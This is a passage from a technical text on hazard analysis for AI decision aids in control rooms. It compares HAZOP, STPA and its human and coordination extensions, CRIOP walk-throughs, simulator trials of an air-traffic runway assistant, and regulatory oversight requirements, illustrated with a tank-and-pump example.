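HAZOP worksheets grow quickly. Guiochet's table has 29 combinations of feature and guideword for a message, so a diagram with 20 messages would give 580 possible deviations. At five minutes each, the team would need about 48 hours. In practice it would dismiss many of them in seconds, but as people tire, they may also dismiss rows that deserve more thought. Guiochet's group built a prototype tool that generates the empty worksheets from the diagrams. This saves clerical work, but the analyst must still judge each deviation.

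A team can save time by reserving the full set of guidewords for messages that could lead to a dangerous command. For the rest, it could use the Structured What-If Checklist Technique, which combines a checklist with open "what if?" questions. ASEMS's *SWIFT* describes it as an efficient alternative where HAZOP is unsuitable, and says teams can also use both. However, the team might wrongly judge a message harmless because no one has examined it closely.

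ICI wanted a method that depended less on the people in the room, but HAZOP has only partly achieved this. ASEMS still lists HAZOP's reliance on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge as a weakness. The guideword "other than" may prompt someone to ask whether the recirculation indicator could be wrong, but only a person who has seen the indicator stick will know that it does so every few weeks.

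The procedure can also keep a team from questioning the design itself. Lihou (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, argues that studies which follow the usual sequence slavishly tend to miss conceptual questions, such as why a design is the best way to achieve its aim. A team could improve the message that tells the operator to close a valve within 40 seconds without asking whether the plant should depend on an operator closing it. It is better to ask this before applying the first guideword, while the concept is still easy to change.

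HAZOP's most serious weakness is that it considers deviations one at a time, while accidents often require several. 580 deviations form 167,910 possible pairs, which is far too many to review. For combinations, ASEMS suggests more detailed techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the sets of failures that could cause it. Stroeve and colleagues built a few critical scenarios by hand to cover combinations for the runway assistant. One version of the distracted-controller scenario adds a wrong landing time.

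Deviations are most likely to combine when they share a cause. In a HAZOP, the frozen flow meter at the tank could appear in three separate rows, as wrong advice, outdated evidence on the screen and a missing withdrawal. The first row might list the displayed reading as a safeguard, and the second might list the withdrawal, but the frozen meter has disabled both. Sorting the finished worksheet by cause instead of by message would put the three rows together and show that the operator has no working safeguard.

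## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

The tank's operator could ruin the pump even if every message from the plant adviser is correct. Suppose the adviser recommends closing the inlet valve, then replaces that advice when the readings change. The operator makes every check in the procedure but follows part of each version. A HAZOP team that applies guidewords to one message at a time could easily miss this, because neither message deviates from what the designers intended.

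System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands in a model of who controls what. Analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which covers a robot used in breast screening, makes the usual argument for STPA, that accidents in complex systems often come from bad timing, wrong assumptions or poor coordination between people and automation while every component works correctly.

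Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances.
4. Work out causal scenarios that explain why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

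### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. At the tank, the losses might be injury, a spill, a ruined pump and lost production. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which engineers can't control. They can control the release, so they treat it as the hazard.

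The analyst then turns each hazard round to get a constraint that the system must satisfy:

| Hazard | State of the system | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | The level is above its limit | The level must stay below its limit |
| Blocked pump | The pump is running and its liquid has nowhere to go | A running pump must always have an open path for its liquid |
| Low tank | The level is too low for the equipment downstream | The level must stay high enough for that equipment |

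Possible causes of a hazard, such as a frozen flow meter or a distracted operator, don't belong in this table. An analyst who listed them now would tend to stop looking for other causes. The constraints also don't specify a solution, so the team can still ask whether to use a larger tank instead of improving the message to the operator. Lihou complained that HAZOP teams tend to miss this kind of question.

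### Turning the sequence diagram into a control structure

A good interaction sequence diagram already contains most of the control structure:

| Sequence diagram | Control structure | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Lane of a person or machine that makes decisions | Controller | Operator; adviser |
| Lane of the physical process | Controlled process | Tank, pump and valves |
| Command | Control action, drawn as an arrow pointing down | "Close the inlet valve" |
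| Display or report | Feedback, drawn as an arrow pointing up | Level reading; colleague's answer |
| Stored information | The controller's process model, meaning its picture of the process | The last flow reading the adviser received |
| Authority mark | Height on the page, or two controllers with arrows to one process | Operator above adviser |

In the control structure for the plant adviser, the operator is at the top. The operator sends valve commands to the control system, which works the valves, and no arrow runs to the valves from the adviser. The operator also accepts or rejects the adviser's recommendations and sends requests to the colleague near the pump, who answers by radio. Readings of level, flow and valve position come back up to both the operator and the adviser.

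Even this simple drawing shows that the colleague's answer never reaches the adviser, a gap that the interdependence table also revealed. An analyst can find it in the control structure by looking for a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar finding at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers drew the control structure of a generic maintenance system for nuclear plants and, just by inspecting it, found missing communication links between parts of the organisation at the same level. The rest of their analysis produced 27 design requirements.

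It is less obvious how to draw the adviser's recommendation. It resembles a command because it tells the operator to do something, but the adviser has no authority over them. Leveson and Thomas connect control with authority and warn that influencing someone isn't the same as controlling them, so by their test the recommendation is feedback. They add that misclassifying it rarely matters much, because the analyst examines missing and late feedback in the last step anyway. For an AI adviser, it seems safer to also examine each recommendation as a command, since operators may follow it like one.

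The authority marks matter most where two controllers can act on one process. Suppose the designers let the adviser close the inlet valve after 30 seconds of silence from the operator. Both the operator and the adviser would then have an arrow to the valve. Leveson and Thomas note that shared control can be useful, such as when several operators can each stop a dangerous operation without asking permission. But each controller may assume the other will act. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer but can slow the response.

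Designers can also draw the control structure before they decide who does what. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) first derive the control responsibilities needed to fly an aircraft safely, then compare ways of dividing them between the pilot and the automation.

Converting a sequence diagram into a control structure removes the time axis. Many unsafe commands depend on order and delay, so analysts need to keep the sequence diagram beside the control structure when they look for them.

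### One unsafe action of each type

Whether a command is safe depends on the circumstances. Closing the inlet valve prevents an overflow if the recirculation line is open and ruins the pump if it is shut. Leveson and Thomas therefore have the analyst write down who gives the command, what the command is, how it goes wrong, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to. For the operator's control of the inlet valve, the four types might be:

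| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not close the inlet valve when the level is heading for its limit | Overflow |
| Given wrongly | The operator closes the inlet valve when the recirculation line is shut | Blocked pump |
| Too early or too late | The operator closes the inlet valve after the level has reached its limit | Overflow |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator keeps the inlet valve closed after the level has returned to normal | Low tank |

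The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as holding a valve closed. If the analyst treats closing and opening the valve as two separate commands, the same problem appears as an "open" command that comes too late.

The circumstances have to describe the plant's actual state, not what someone believes it to be. "The operator closes the valve when they wrongly think the line is open" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes. An analyst who wrote that might never consider an operator who knew the line was shut but pressed the wrong button.

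Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that claim doesn't extend to the circumstances that make an action unsafe. An analyst who doesn't know that the pump needs an open path will leave out the second row of the table, however carefully they consider all four types. STPA therefore depends on the team's knowledge, as HAZOP does.

HAZOP and STPA treat safeguards differently. The runway assistant's HAZOP team counted on the controller to deal with a fast aircraft that the assistant missed. In STPA, the analyst would keep "the assistant does not reorder the aircraft when one is approaching too fast" on the list of unsafe control actions, because the controller might not notice. This guards against optimism about safeguards, but it produces a long list without showing which items are likely. Deciding what to fix first still requires human reliability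 analysis or some other source of probabilities.

### When new advice overlaps with old

Suppose a blocked outlet makes the tank level rise, and the adviser recommends closing the inlet valve. The operator accepts, opens the recirculation line, gets the colleague's confirmation and checks that the recommendation still stands. The outlet then clears and the level starts to fall. Just as the operator sends the command to close the inlet valve, the adviser replaces its advice with "Level falling: close the recirculation line."

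In STPA, an analyst would record the danger of acting on outdated advice as the unsafe control action "the operator closes the inlet valve when the level is already falling". This action could leave the tank too low.

The worse danger comes when the operator then reads the new advice and closes the recirculation line. The inlet valve is already shut, so the pump has nowhere to send its liquid. Each set of advice is safe if the operator follows all of it, but finishing the old set and then starting the new one ruins the pump.

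An analyst can find this combination by asking when the command "close the recirculation line" would block the pump, which is whenever the inlet valve is shut. The sequence diagram then shows how the operator could reach this combination. In the timing analysis, revising the advice mainly delayed the operator, but here it can cause damage even when there is plenty of time.

### Two causal scenarios and their requirements

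To explain an unsafe action, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider whether the controller failed, decided badly, followed an unsafe command from someone else or had an incorrect model of the process. Their example of an incorrect model involves an aircraft's automatic brakes. The wheels can stop turning for a moment while the brakes correct a skid. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero, but the brake computer then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

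The adviser's new recommendation could have a similar cause. Suppose the inlet valve takes 15 seconds to close, and the adviser receives only a position signal that changes once the valve has closed completely. In the adviser's data, the valve is still open for those 15 seconds, so closing the recirculation line looks safe. The operator has just accepted one recommendation from the adviser and has no reason to think that the next one ignores it. Three requirements follow:

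- The adviser must receive each valve command when the operator sends it, as well as the valve's position.
- Advice that replaces earlier advice must list the steps the operator has already taken and identify any to reverse.
- The control system must reject any command that would leave the running pump without an open path.

The last requirement gives the most protection, because it works even if the adviser is wrong and the operator is in a hurry. But it depends on the control system detecting whether the recirculation line is open, which leads to another scenario.

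In this scenario, the operator gives the right commands in the right order, but the equipment doesn't carry one of them out. The operator tries to open the recirculation line before closing the inlet valve, but the recirculation valve jams shut. Its indicator, which sometimes sticks, still shows "open" from the last time someone used the valve. The radio is busy, so the operator relies on the indicator. The control system uses the same signal and allows the inlet valve to close, which blocks the pump.

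The requirement here is to measure the flow in the recirculation line instead of relying on the valve's indicator. The control system would keep the inlet valve open until it detected that flow, and the operator and the adviser would see the same measurement. The team would then have to check that this didn't create a new hazard. If the flow sensor failed, for example, the control system could keep the inlet valve open while the tank overflowed.

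A complete scenario includes the reason the information was wrong or missing. A designer can't tell what to change from "The operator closes the line because they missed the valve's position." The cause could be a symbol on another screen, a delayed signal or a telephone call, and each would need a different remedy.

This is harder when the controller is an AI. Engineers can look up the rule a brake computer uses to determine that an aircraft has stopped, but a trained model may have no such rule to inspect. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three kinds of AI, including a linear regression system that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies and leaves the decision to them. They found that the main steps still worked but needed adapting for opaque models, greater autonomy and complex output. Linear regression is far easier to inspect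 than the generative models in another of their cases. When an AI adviser is opaque, the analyst may have to describe the conditions in which it gave poor advice in tests, without identifying the internal cause.

Writing scenarios also takes skill. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) presents a newer technique for this step, following eight years of testing, and advises analysts to train and practise with a qualified instructor.

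### Asking why the unsafe action seemed right

Basic STPA treats a human controller much like a computer. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) extend it to work out why an unsafe action could seem appropriate to the person at the time. They demonstrate the extension on Air France 447, the airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, by examining how pilots control the aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall.

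The analyst considers what the operator believed, how they came to believe it and how they chose what to do. These beliefs can be about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, or the surroundings. For example, an operator who closes the recirculation line while the inlet valve is shut may have believed that the new advice took account of the valve command they had just sent. They had no evidence against this, because the adviser's screen showed only the latest recommendation. They followed the advice because the adviser was usually right and its instruction was simple.

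The fuller explanation suggests a display that shows the position of both valves beside the advice. The label "operator error" would be accurate, but it would give the designers little to work with. In *Engineering for humans*, the thesis behind the extension, France also uses the method to compare how several designs would affect the operator's behaviour. A team could compare the valve display with one that keeps the old advice visible but crossed out.

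An unpublished paper, *Applying H-STPA on a nuclear I&C system* (2026), reports a trial of the extension on a Finnish nuclear plant's feedwater control system, which regulates the supply of water that the plant turns into steam. The researchers chose two manual control actions and adapted France's method into interviews with experienced operators about the reasons for unsafe behaviour. This produced 15 detailed loss scenarios in addition to those from ordinary STPA. The paper describes the new scenarios as richer and more specific to the plant.

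That is a useful gain from only two actions, but the interviews may have contributed as much to it as the extension did. Experienced operators would probably improve any hazard analysis, as the radio call at the tank suggests. In a fairer test, two teams would interview the same operators, but only one team would use France's questions. The number of scenarios is also a weak measure of value, because 15 scenarios could lead to 15 design changes or to one. The study was about modernising plant controls, so analysts working on an AI adviser would have to add questions about when operators trust its advice.

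### When operator and AI control the same process

The extension for human operators covers one person's reasoning. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson developed a further extension, now known as STPA-Coordination, for hazards that arise between decision-makers. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) apply it to teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*.

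The adviser that closes the inlet valve after 30 seconds without a response from the operator shows why coordination needs its own analysis. Suppose the operator clicks on the recommendation to read the explanation. The adviser registers the click as a response and stops its timer. The operator, still reading, expects the valve to close automatically when the time is up. Neither closes it, and the tank overflows. An analyst who considered only the operator or only the adviser might assume that the other would close the valve.

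STPA-Coordination has nine elements for the analyst to check, including authority, communication, common understanding and predictability. In this example, the operator and the adviser interpret the click differently. The operator also can't predict whether the valve will close, because the screen doesn't show that the timer has stopped. One requirement would be a separate button for "I will handle this", so that opening the explanation no longer stops the timer.

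The most detailed results come from military aviation. Pennington's master's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (2024), used STPA-Coordination to analyse a human pilot flying with AI wingmen. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which Pennington reduced to 83 design considerations. The method can therefore give designers a lot of material, but the scenarios could not be checked against actual flights because the system was only a concept.

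*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of real operators on a five-day Norwegian military course. Trainees controlled up to three drones, first in a simulator and then in flight. They alternated between two roles: a mission operator, who assigned tasks, and a vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes.

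Three of their findings would matter in a control room. Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, especially when they had just swapped roles. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" sometimes came so fast that operators missed other cues. Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. The researchers recommended showing more clearly who has authority and what each drone is doing.

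Stensrud and colleagues claim that STPA-Coordination made their analysis more complete than ad hoc methods could, but they did not try another method on the same data. They had also observed many of the problems before they started the analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that the nine elements help analysts organise coordination problems than that they help analysts predict them, and analysts need to predict problems when an AI isn't yet in use.

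### Four methods in three mining cases

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, gave practitioners four methods to try on the same cases. The cases were driverless haul trucks at a surface mine, an automated machine that cuts coal underground, and a coal processing plant run by remote control. The University of Queensland team held a one-day workshop on each case in 2021, with eight or nine people from the industry. Besides STPA, the participants tried:

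- Preliminary hazard analysis, a guided discussion of what could go wrong, with its causes, consequences and controls.
- Failure mode and effects criticality analysis (FMECA), in which the team lists how each component or function could fail and ranks the effects.
- Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), in which the team considers the different ways people might approach a task, such as following the procedure, copying what worked last time, guessing or putting it off. The team then decides whether the design should encourage, tolerate or prevent each one.

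Afterwards, participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

STPA came second for effectiveness and last for ease of learning, but the differences in effectiveness are too small to support a ranking. The ratings come from only eight or nine people per method because the team has no follow-up surveys from the haul-truck workshop. If three people had each given STPA one more point on a single question, it would have tied with SAfER.

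The workshops also put STPA at a disadvantage. Each method got about 75 minutes, always in the same order, and STPA came last. Most participants already knew preliminary hazard analysis and FMECA but had never used STPA or SAfER. However, they may have rated STPA and SAfER generously because the methods were new to them. The cases were hypothetical, and the ratings measure participants' opinions of the methods, not how many real hazards each one found.

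The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. They liked the STPA diagram because drawing it together gave the team a shared view of the system, although it took some time. With the diagram drawn, they found it fairly easy to look for problems between people and machines. With FMECA, they struggled to think about human interactions rather than equipment. Preliminary hazard analysis was easy but relied on experience, which is a weakness when the technology is new. SAfER gave new insights into how people make decisions, but no workshop completed the analysis.

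Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested starting with an STPA-style diagram of the interactions between people and machines. For a new system, the team would then apply a version of FMECA built around the control actions, followed by a refined SAfER. Nobody had tested this combination, but the first stage would take a control-room team very little work if it already had a sequence diagram to convert.

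### What STPA and guidewords each miss

The mining study didn't include HAZOP, so it doesn't show whether a team that uses STPA still needs guidewords. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods built on their theory of accidents can include all the results of older techniques such as HAZOP. They base this on the theory, which treats a chain of failures as a special case of inadequate control. But Hassall and colleagues screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and found that comparisons between traditional and newer methods gave equivocal results.

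STPA is better at finding dangers that arise between messages or from a message missing from the diagram. Examples at the tank are the mixture of old and new advice, the colleague's answer that never reaches the adviser, and the timer that leaves the valve open. STPA also extends more easily beyond the control room. If managers judged operators by how often they accepted the adviser's recommendations, the analyst could add the managers above the operator and ask what unsafe actions this pressure might cause.

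Guidewords are better at finding unexpected behaviour in the equipment and faults in the detail of a message. A team applying "reverse" to the flow in the recirculation line would ask whether liquid could run backwards through it. With "part of", they would consider a recommendation that arrives without its reason. An STPA analyst could find both problems while writing scenarios, but would have to think of them unprompted. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure doesn't normally show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. A fire near the pump could disable the recirculation valve and drive away the colleague who checks it, but the control structure wouldn't show that the two are a few metres apart.

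A team with time for both methods could start with STPA, while the designers can still change who controls what, and apply guidewords once the designers have specified the messages. The STPA scenarios would help the team decide which messages need the full set of guidewords. If only six of the 20 messages in the earlier example appeared in the scenarios, the number of deviations to examine in full would fall from 580 to 174, and the team would check the other 14 messages more quickly.

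## Testing the analysis and deciding on deployment

The timing analysis, error predictions, HAZOP and STPA have each led to proposed changes to the plant adviser. The team now has to turn these into requirements that engineers can build and testers can check. Each requirement should be traceable to a named step in the interaction sequence diagram. If the designers later change that step, they can find every requirement that depends on it. If a manager wants to drop a requirement to save money, the team can say which hazard would return.

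For the tank, three entries might read:

| Step | Finding | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Check that the adviser has current readings | A frozen flow meter misleads both the adviser and the operator | The screen shows the age of each reading, beside an independent flow measurement | Freeze the meter in a simulator and count the operators who notice before accepting the advice |
| 4.3 Check that the recommendation still stands | The adviser can withdraw its advice just after the check | The control system holds the valve command until the operator responds to the withdrawal | Withdraw the advice one second after the check |
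| 4.4 Close the inlet valve | The recirculation valve can jam while its indicator shows "open" | The control system keeps the inlet open until it measures flow in the recirculation line | Jam the valve with the indicator at "open" |

"The operator must be aware of withdrawals" would be a poor requirement because it doesn't specify what the engineers should build or what the testers should measure.

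Stroeve and colleagues also suggest turning the assumptions behind the analysis into requirements once the results are acceptable. For example, if the analysts assumed a certain failure rate for a communication link, that rate becomes the highest the designers may allow. Assumptions about people and the plant can become conditions of use. Operators might be allowed to use the plant adviser only while a colleague is on duty near the pump and the inflow stays within the range of the training data.

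Someone has to check that these conditions still hold. The timing estimate assumed that the operator is on the telephone one time in ten, which gave about a 9 per cent chance of responding too late. If plant records showed one time in five, the chance would be about 17 per cent. Operators can't be expected to remember every condition during a disturbance, so when the inflow leaves the permitted range, the adviser should switch itself off and show that it is off.

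Stroeve and colleagues recommend logging every hazard and human-factors problem and noting whether the remedy worked. They also recommend repeating the HAZOP as the design matures, first on an early prototype, then on a realistic one, and again once procedures and training are in place.

### Walking through scenarios with operators

A walk-through is a cheap way to test the analysis before building a simulator trial. CRIOP, a Norwegian method for checking control rooms, combines a walk-through with checklists. It began in 1990 with offshore oil platforms, and the current edition, Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues' *CRIOP* (2025), also covers ships' bridges, drillers' cabins and other control centres.

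The checklists have seven parts: general questions, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures, and training. A shortlist of ten questions is also provided for a quick review. A team using it would check whether future users helped define the project, whether the task analysis covers operators who have drifted "out of the loop", and whether the screens let an operator understand the situation at a glance.

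The checklists cover the work as designers imagine it, while in the scenario analysis the group explores how people would actually do it. The group lays out the events in a chart with one row per actor and time running from left to right. A team with an interaction sequence diagram already has most of this chart. At each important decision, the group asks whether the operator could notice what had happened, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

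In the tank example, the person leading the walk-through might announce that the adviser has just withdrawn its advice and ask the operator what happens next. The operator might answer that they would be facing the radio and wouldn't see the screen. The team would then have found an error in the diagram with only an afternoon's work. The operator's estimate of how long they would face the radio is less reliable, because they aren't under time pressure in a meeting room.

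The 2025 edition adds material on automation and AI, including the EU's AI rules and an appendix of guidelines on human-AI collaboration. It also recommends assessing whether both the users and the technology are ready. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) lists weaknesses of AI that a team could build scenarios around, including poor performance outside the training data, hidden biases and the lack of any model of cause and effect.

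Johnsen and Park also note that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The operator using the plant adviser has 40 seconds. That may be enough to carry out a practised response to good advice, but is unlikely to be enough to work out that the advice is wrong and find a better response. A walk-through should therefore include at least one scenario in which the operator has to recognise that the advice is wrong.

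Teams have used the new edition on the remotely operated platform Neptun Deep and an autonomous ferry in Stockholm, which suggests it is practical. Johnsen and colleagues also suggest having a language model select the relevant questions and people review the selection. That would save time, but the reviewers would need to check the rejected questions too, because a wrongly omitted question is harder to spot than a wrongly included one.

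### The HAIKU review

The HAIKU project also reviewed its designs, including the runway assistant, against a set of 160 human-factors questions. Kirwan and colleagues started with existing requirements for European air traffic management and added questions about trust, explanations and AI failure. A designer, an operational user, an AI developer and a human-factors specialist go through the questions together. For each one, they decide that the design meets the requirement, that the requirement is irrelevant, that it is too early to tell, or that the design has to change.

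In its published answers for the runway assistant, the team said that the screen was uncluttered but that some levels of explanation had confused users. It left the contrast of the magenta markings for a later test. The team judged the question about fatigue not applicable because the assistant required no sustained performance. That judgement seems hasty, since a controller has to supervise the assistant for as long as it is on.

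The team also answered "yes" when asked whether alerts attract attention, because the alert was "pretty clear", although some participants had missed the arrows that mark a change. A "yes" in such a review is only an opinion unless a test result supports it.

Kirwan and colleagues report that each analysis takes one to five days. A team that finished the 160 questions in one eight-hour day would have three minutes per question, which is enough to find obvious gaps but not to settle whether a controller would detect a wrong landing order.

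The list has since changed. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) has 165 requirements in eight areas and reports applying them to three prototypes. The project teams found the approach acceptable, and it worked for designs at different stages. However, Kirwan also wrote CRIOP's appendix on AI and co-wrote the 2026 assessment of the runway assistant, so agreement among these sources is weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

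### The runway assistant in the simulator

In a simulator trial, operators have to act instead of describing what they would do. In the runway assistant's spring 2025 trial, the eight licensed controllers used the Alicante tower simulator one at a time. They were 23 to 48 years old and had 3 to 17 years' experience.

After training with the assistant, each controller worked through a long scenario that included a busy period of 40 arrivals and departures per hour. They could choose whether to use the assistant, which ran on a laptop. Afterwards, researchers interviewed them about its usefulness, accuracy and performance. Stroeve and colleagues give these examples of what the team wanted to establish and what controllers said:

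| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise a poor landing order and suggest a better one | Some said the assistant adapted well when pilots didn't follow instructions; some found its orders inefficient |
| Adjust to the controller's own changes | All agreed that it did |
| Explain each order and change | Controllers found the explanations clear |
| Explain changes with little delay | Mostly satisfactory, but some wanted more time to react |

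The controllers particularly valued the assistant as an extra safety net that drew attention to possible conflicts. They were less impressed with its effect on efficiency, because it was more cautious than some of them and didn't adapt to individual styles. They also asked for audible critical warnings, shorter explanations in heavy traffic and faster updates.

These results are useful for improving the design, but they are mostly opinions. The published results don't include response times, counts of missed changes or a comparison with the same traffic handled without the assistant. Controllers were free to ignore the assistant, which made the trial realistic but also made any effect on their performance harder to measure. The trial also didn't test whether controllers would detect wrong advice, although the HAZOP team had recommended testing this.

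Even a perfect result on that test would have left a lot of doubt. If the researchers had shown each of the eight controllers one wrong order and all eight had caught it, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31 per cent, because at that rate all eight would catch the error about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that controllers miss fewer than 5 per cent of wrong orders, the researchers would have needed to show one to each of 59 controllers and have all 59 catch it.

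Trials of this size are common because licensed controllers are scarce. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) describes a five-day simulator trial of CODA, the assistant that takes over routine work, with four controllers. A team could get more data by showing each person several wrong recommendations, but participants who have caught one will be looking for the next, so the first error each person meets is the best guide to what would happen on an ordinary shift.

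Simulation also takes a lot of time and staff. Stroeve and colleagues put the runway assistant's trial at 90 days and eight people, including preparation and analysis, and the questionnaire review at one day and six people. If all eight people worked throughout, the trial took 720 person-days, about nine-tenths of the total effort for all the methods they list. It therefore makes sense to do a walk-through or questionnaire first and fix the problems it finds before booking the simulator.

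### Rating the prototype

Stroeve and colleagues combined the evidence into ratings for seven areas, judged against how the tower works today. "Acceptable" means good performance. "Tolerable" means middling performance that benefits in other areas might justify. "Unacceptable" means the design has to change. Where the evidence couldn't separate two or more ratings, they gave all of them:

| Area | Early version | Final prototype | A remaining concern |
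|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Controllers may not detect a wrong order |
| Resilience (coping with disturbances) | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | The landing-time model learned from simulated traffic |
| Human factors | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | Some explanations arrive late |
| Accountability (showing that the organisation manages the risks) | Any of the three | Acceptable or tolerable | There is no method yet for monitoring risk in service |
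| Responsibility | Any of the three | Any of the three | Nobody has defined the developers' responsibilities |
| Liability | Not rated | Tolerable or unacceptable | A controller may be liable after following bad advice |
| Efficiency | Not rated | Tolerable | The assistant is sometimes too cautious |

They concluded that the prototype was not yet ready for testing in an operational environment, which is level 7 on the nine-level scales they use for the readiness of the technology and its users. Their recommendations included training the landing-time model on real traffic and defining who is responsible for what.

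This was the right decision given the evidence, though the ratings are less certain than they look. Stroeve and colleagues call them illustrative. The evidence on accountability and responsibility came largely from an interview with one director, whose organisation was helping to develop the assistant and had no AI in operation. The safety rating is based partly on controllers' favourable opinions.

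The ratings are most useful for showing how a change in one area affects another. For example, adapting the assistant to each controller's style would improve efficiency but could make it less valuable for safety. The change could also expose a controller to more blame if an accident happened under a less cautious setting.

Stroeve and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the uncertainty. The team could add wrong orders to the simulator sessions, and test the landing-time model on real data that includes unusual winds and military aircraft. It could also build a computer model of the runway and run it many times, with varying reaction times for controllers and pilots, to estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it shouldn't. The computer model could cover far more situations than eight controllers can, but it would need realistic figures for how people respond to the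 assistant, which only trials or operations can supply.

### What regulators ask for

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) guides the commission's staff in reviewing the human-factors work behind a nuclear control room. It divides that work into 12 elements, including lessons from earlier plants, function allocation, task analysis, staffing, interface design, procedures and training. Later elements cover validation, in which crews handle normal and abnormal conditions in a realistic simulator, and monitoring of human performance once the plant is running. The guide predates today's AI advisers, but a plant introducing one would need the same evidence. Traceable requirements would help reviewers follow a feature on the screen back to the task that needs it.

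EASA's guidance for machine learning in aviation gives developers a list of numbered objectives, as a step towards formal certification rules that don't yet exist. The runway assistant's team rewrote the relevant objectives so it could test them, and this changed some of them. For example, one EASA objective is for the system to tolerate users' errors. The team instead tested whether the assistant adjusted to manual inputs and continued making recommendations. All eight controllers agreed that it did, but a controller who deliberately changes the order hasn't made an error. To test the original objective, the team would need a controller to click on the wrong aircraft. An analyst should therefore keep the regulator's wording beside the team's version and check that a system that passes the team's test would also meet the regulator's objective.

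The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

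The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so an adviser in a grid control room could fall under the earlier date. For aviation, Stroeve and colleagues explain that the Act instead amended aviation law so that the Act's requirements have to be taken into account in that law. The runway assistant's developers would therefore meet those requirements mainly through aviation rules.

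The Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their use and has no general ban on generative AI in safety-critical systems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* therefore overstates the law when it claims that the Act currently rules out such use. However, a generative model that invents facts might not meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

Johnsen and Park think human oversight is too narrow a goal. They prefer "meaningful human control", which also depends on staffing, training, workload and how the organisation learns from accidents. A stop button for the plant adviser would let the operator intervene, but the operator would have little control if they had ten seconds to decide and three other alarms to deal with. The time margin and the list of what the operator must observe are better evidence of control than the button.

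### Signs of a poor analysis

The person who approves deployment may not have taken part in the analysis, and a long report can make a weak analysis look thorough. The quickest check is to look at the scenarios. If the only diagram shows correct advice arriving on a quiet day, the team has described only how it hopes the system will work. There should also be diagrams for wrong advice, lost connections, shift changes and advice that changes halfway through a task.

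A diagram without timings is another bad sign. It may show the operator checking a recommendation before the valve closes, even though there isn't time to do so. If all the times began as designers' estimates, the approver should ask which ones the team has since measured.

The approver can then point to any recommendation in the diagram and ask what happens if the operator does nothing. If the team has not specified a rule for this case, or two members give different answers, the software still follows a rule that somebody chose while writing the code, and nobody has analysed whether that rule is safe.

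The list of participants is equally useful for finding gaps in the analysis. Without an operator, the team would probably have missed the radio call at the tank, because it wasn't in the written procedure. A supervisor who last worked a shift years ago isn't an adequate substitute for one. Reviews with no one who understands the model, such as the runway assistant's HAZOP, have the opposite gap.

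A good analysis should also identify some weaknesses. If the safeguard in every row is "the operator will notice", or the answer to every question is "yes", the approver should ask for test results showing that operators did notice.

### After the model changes

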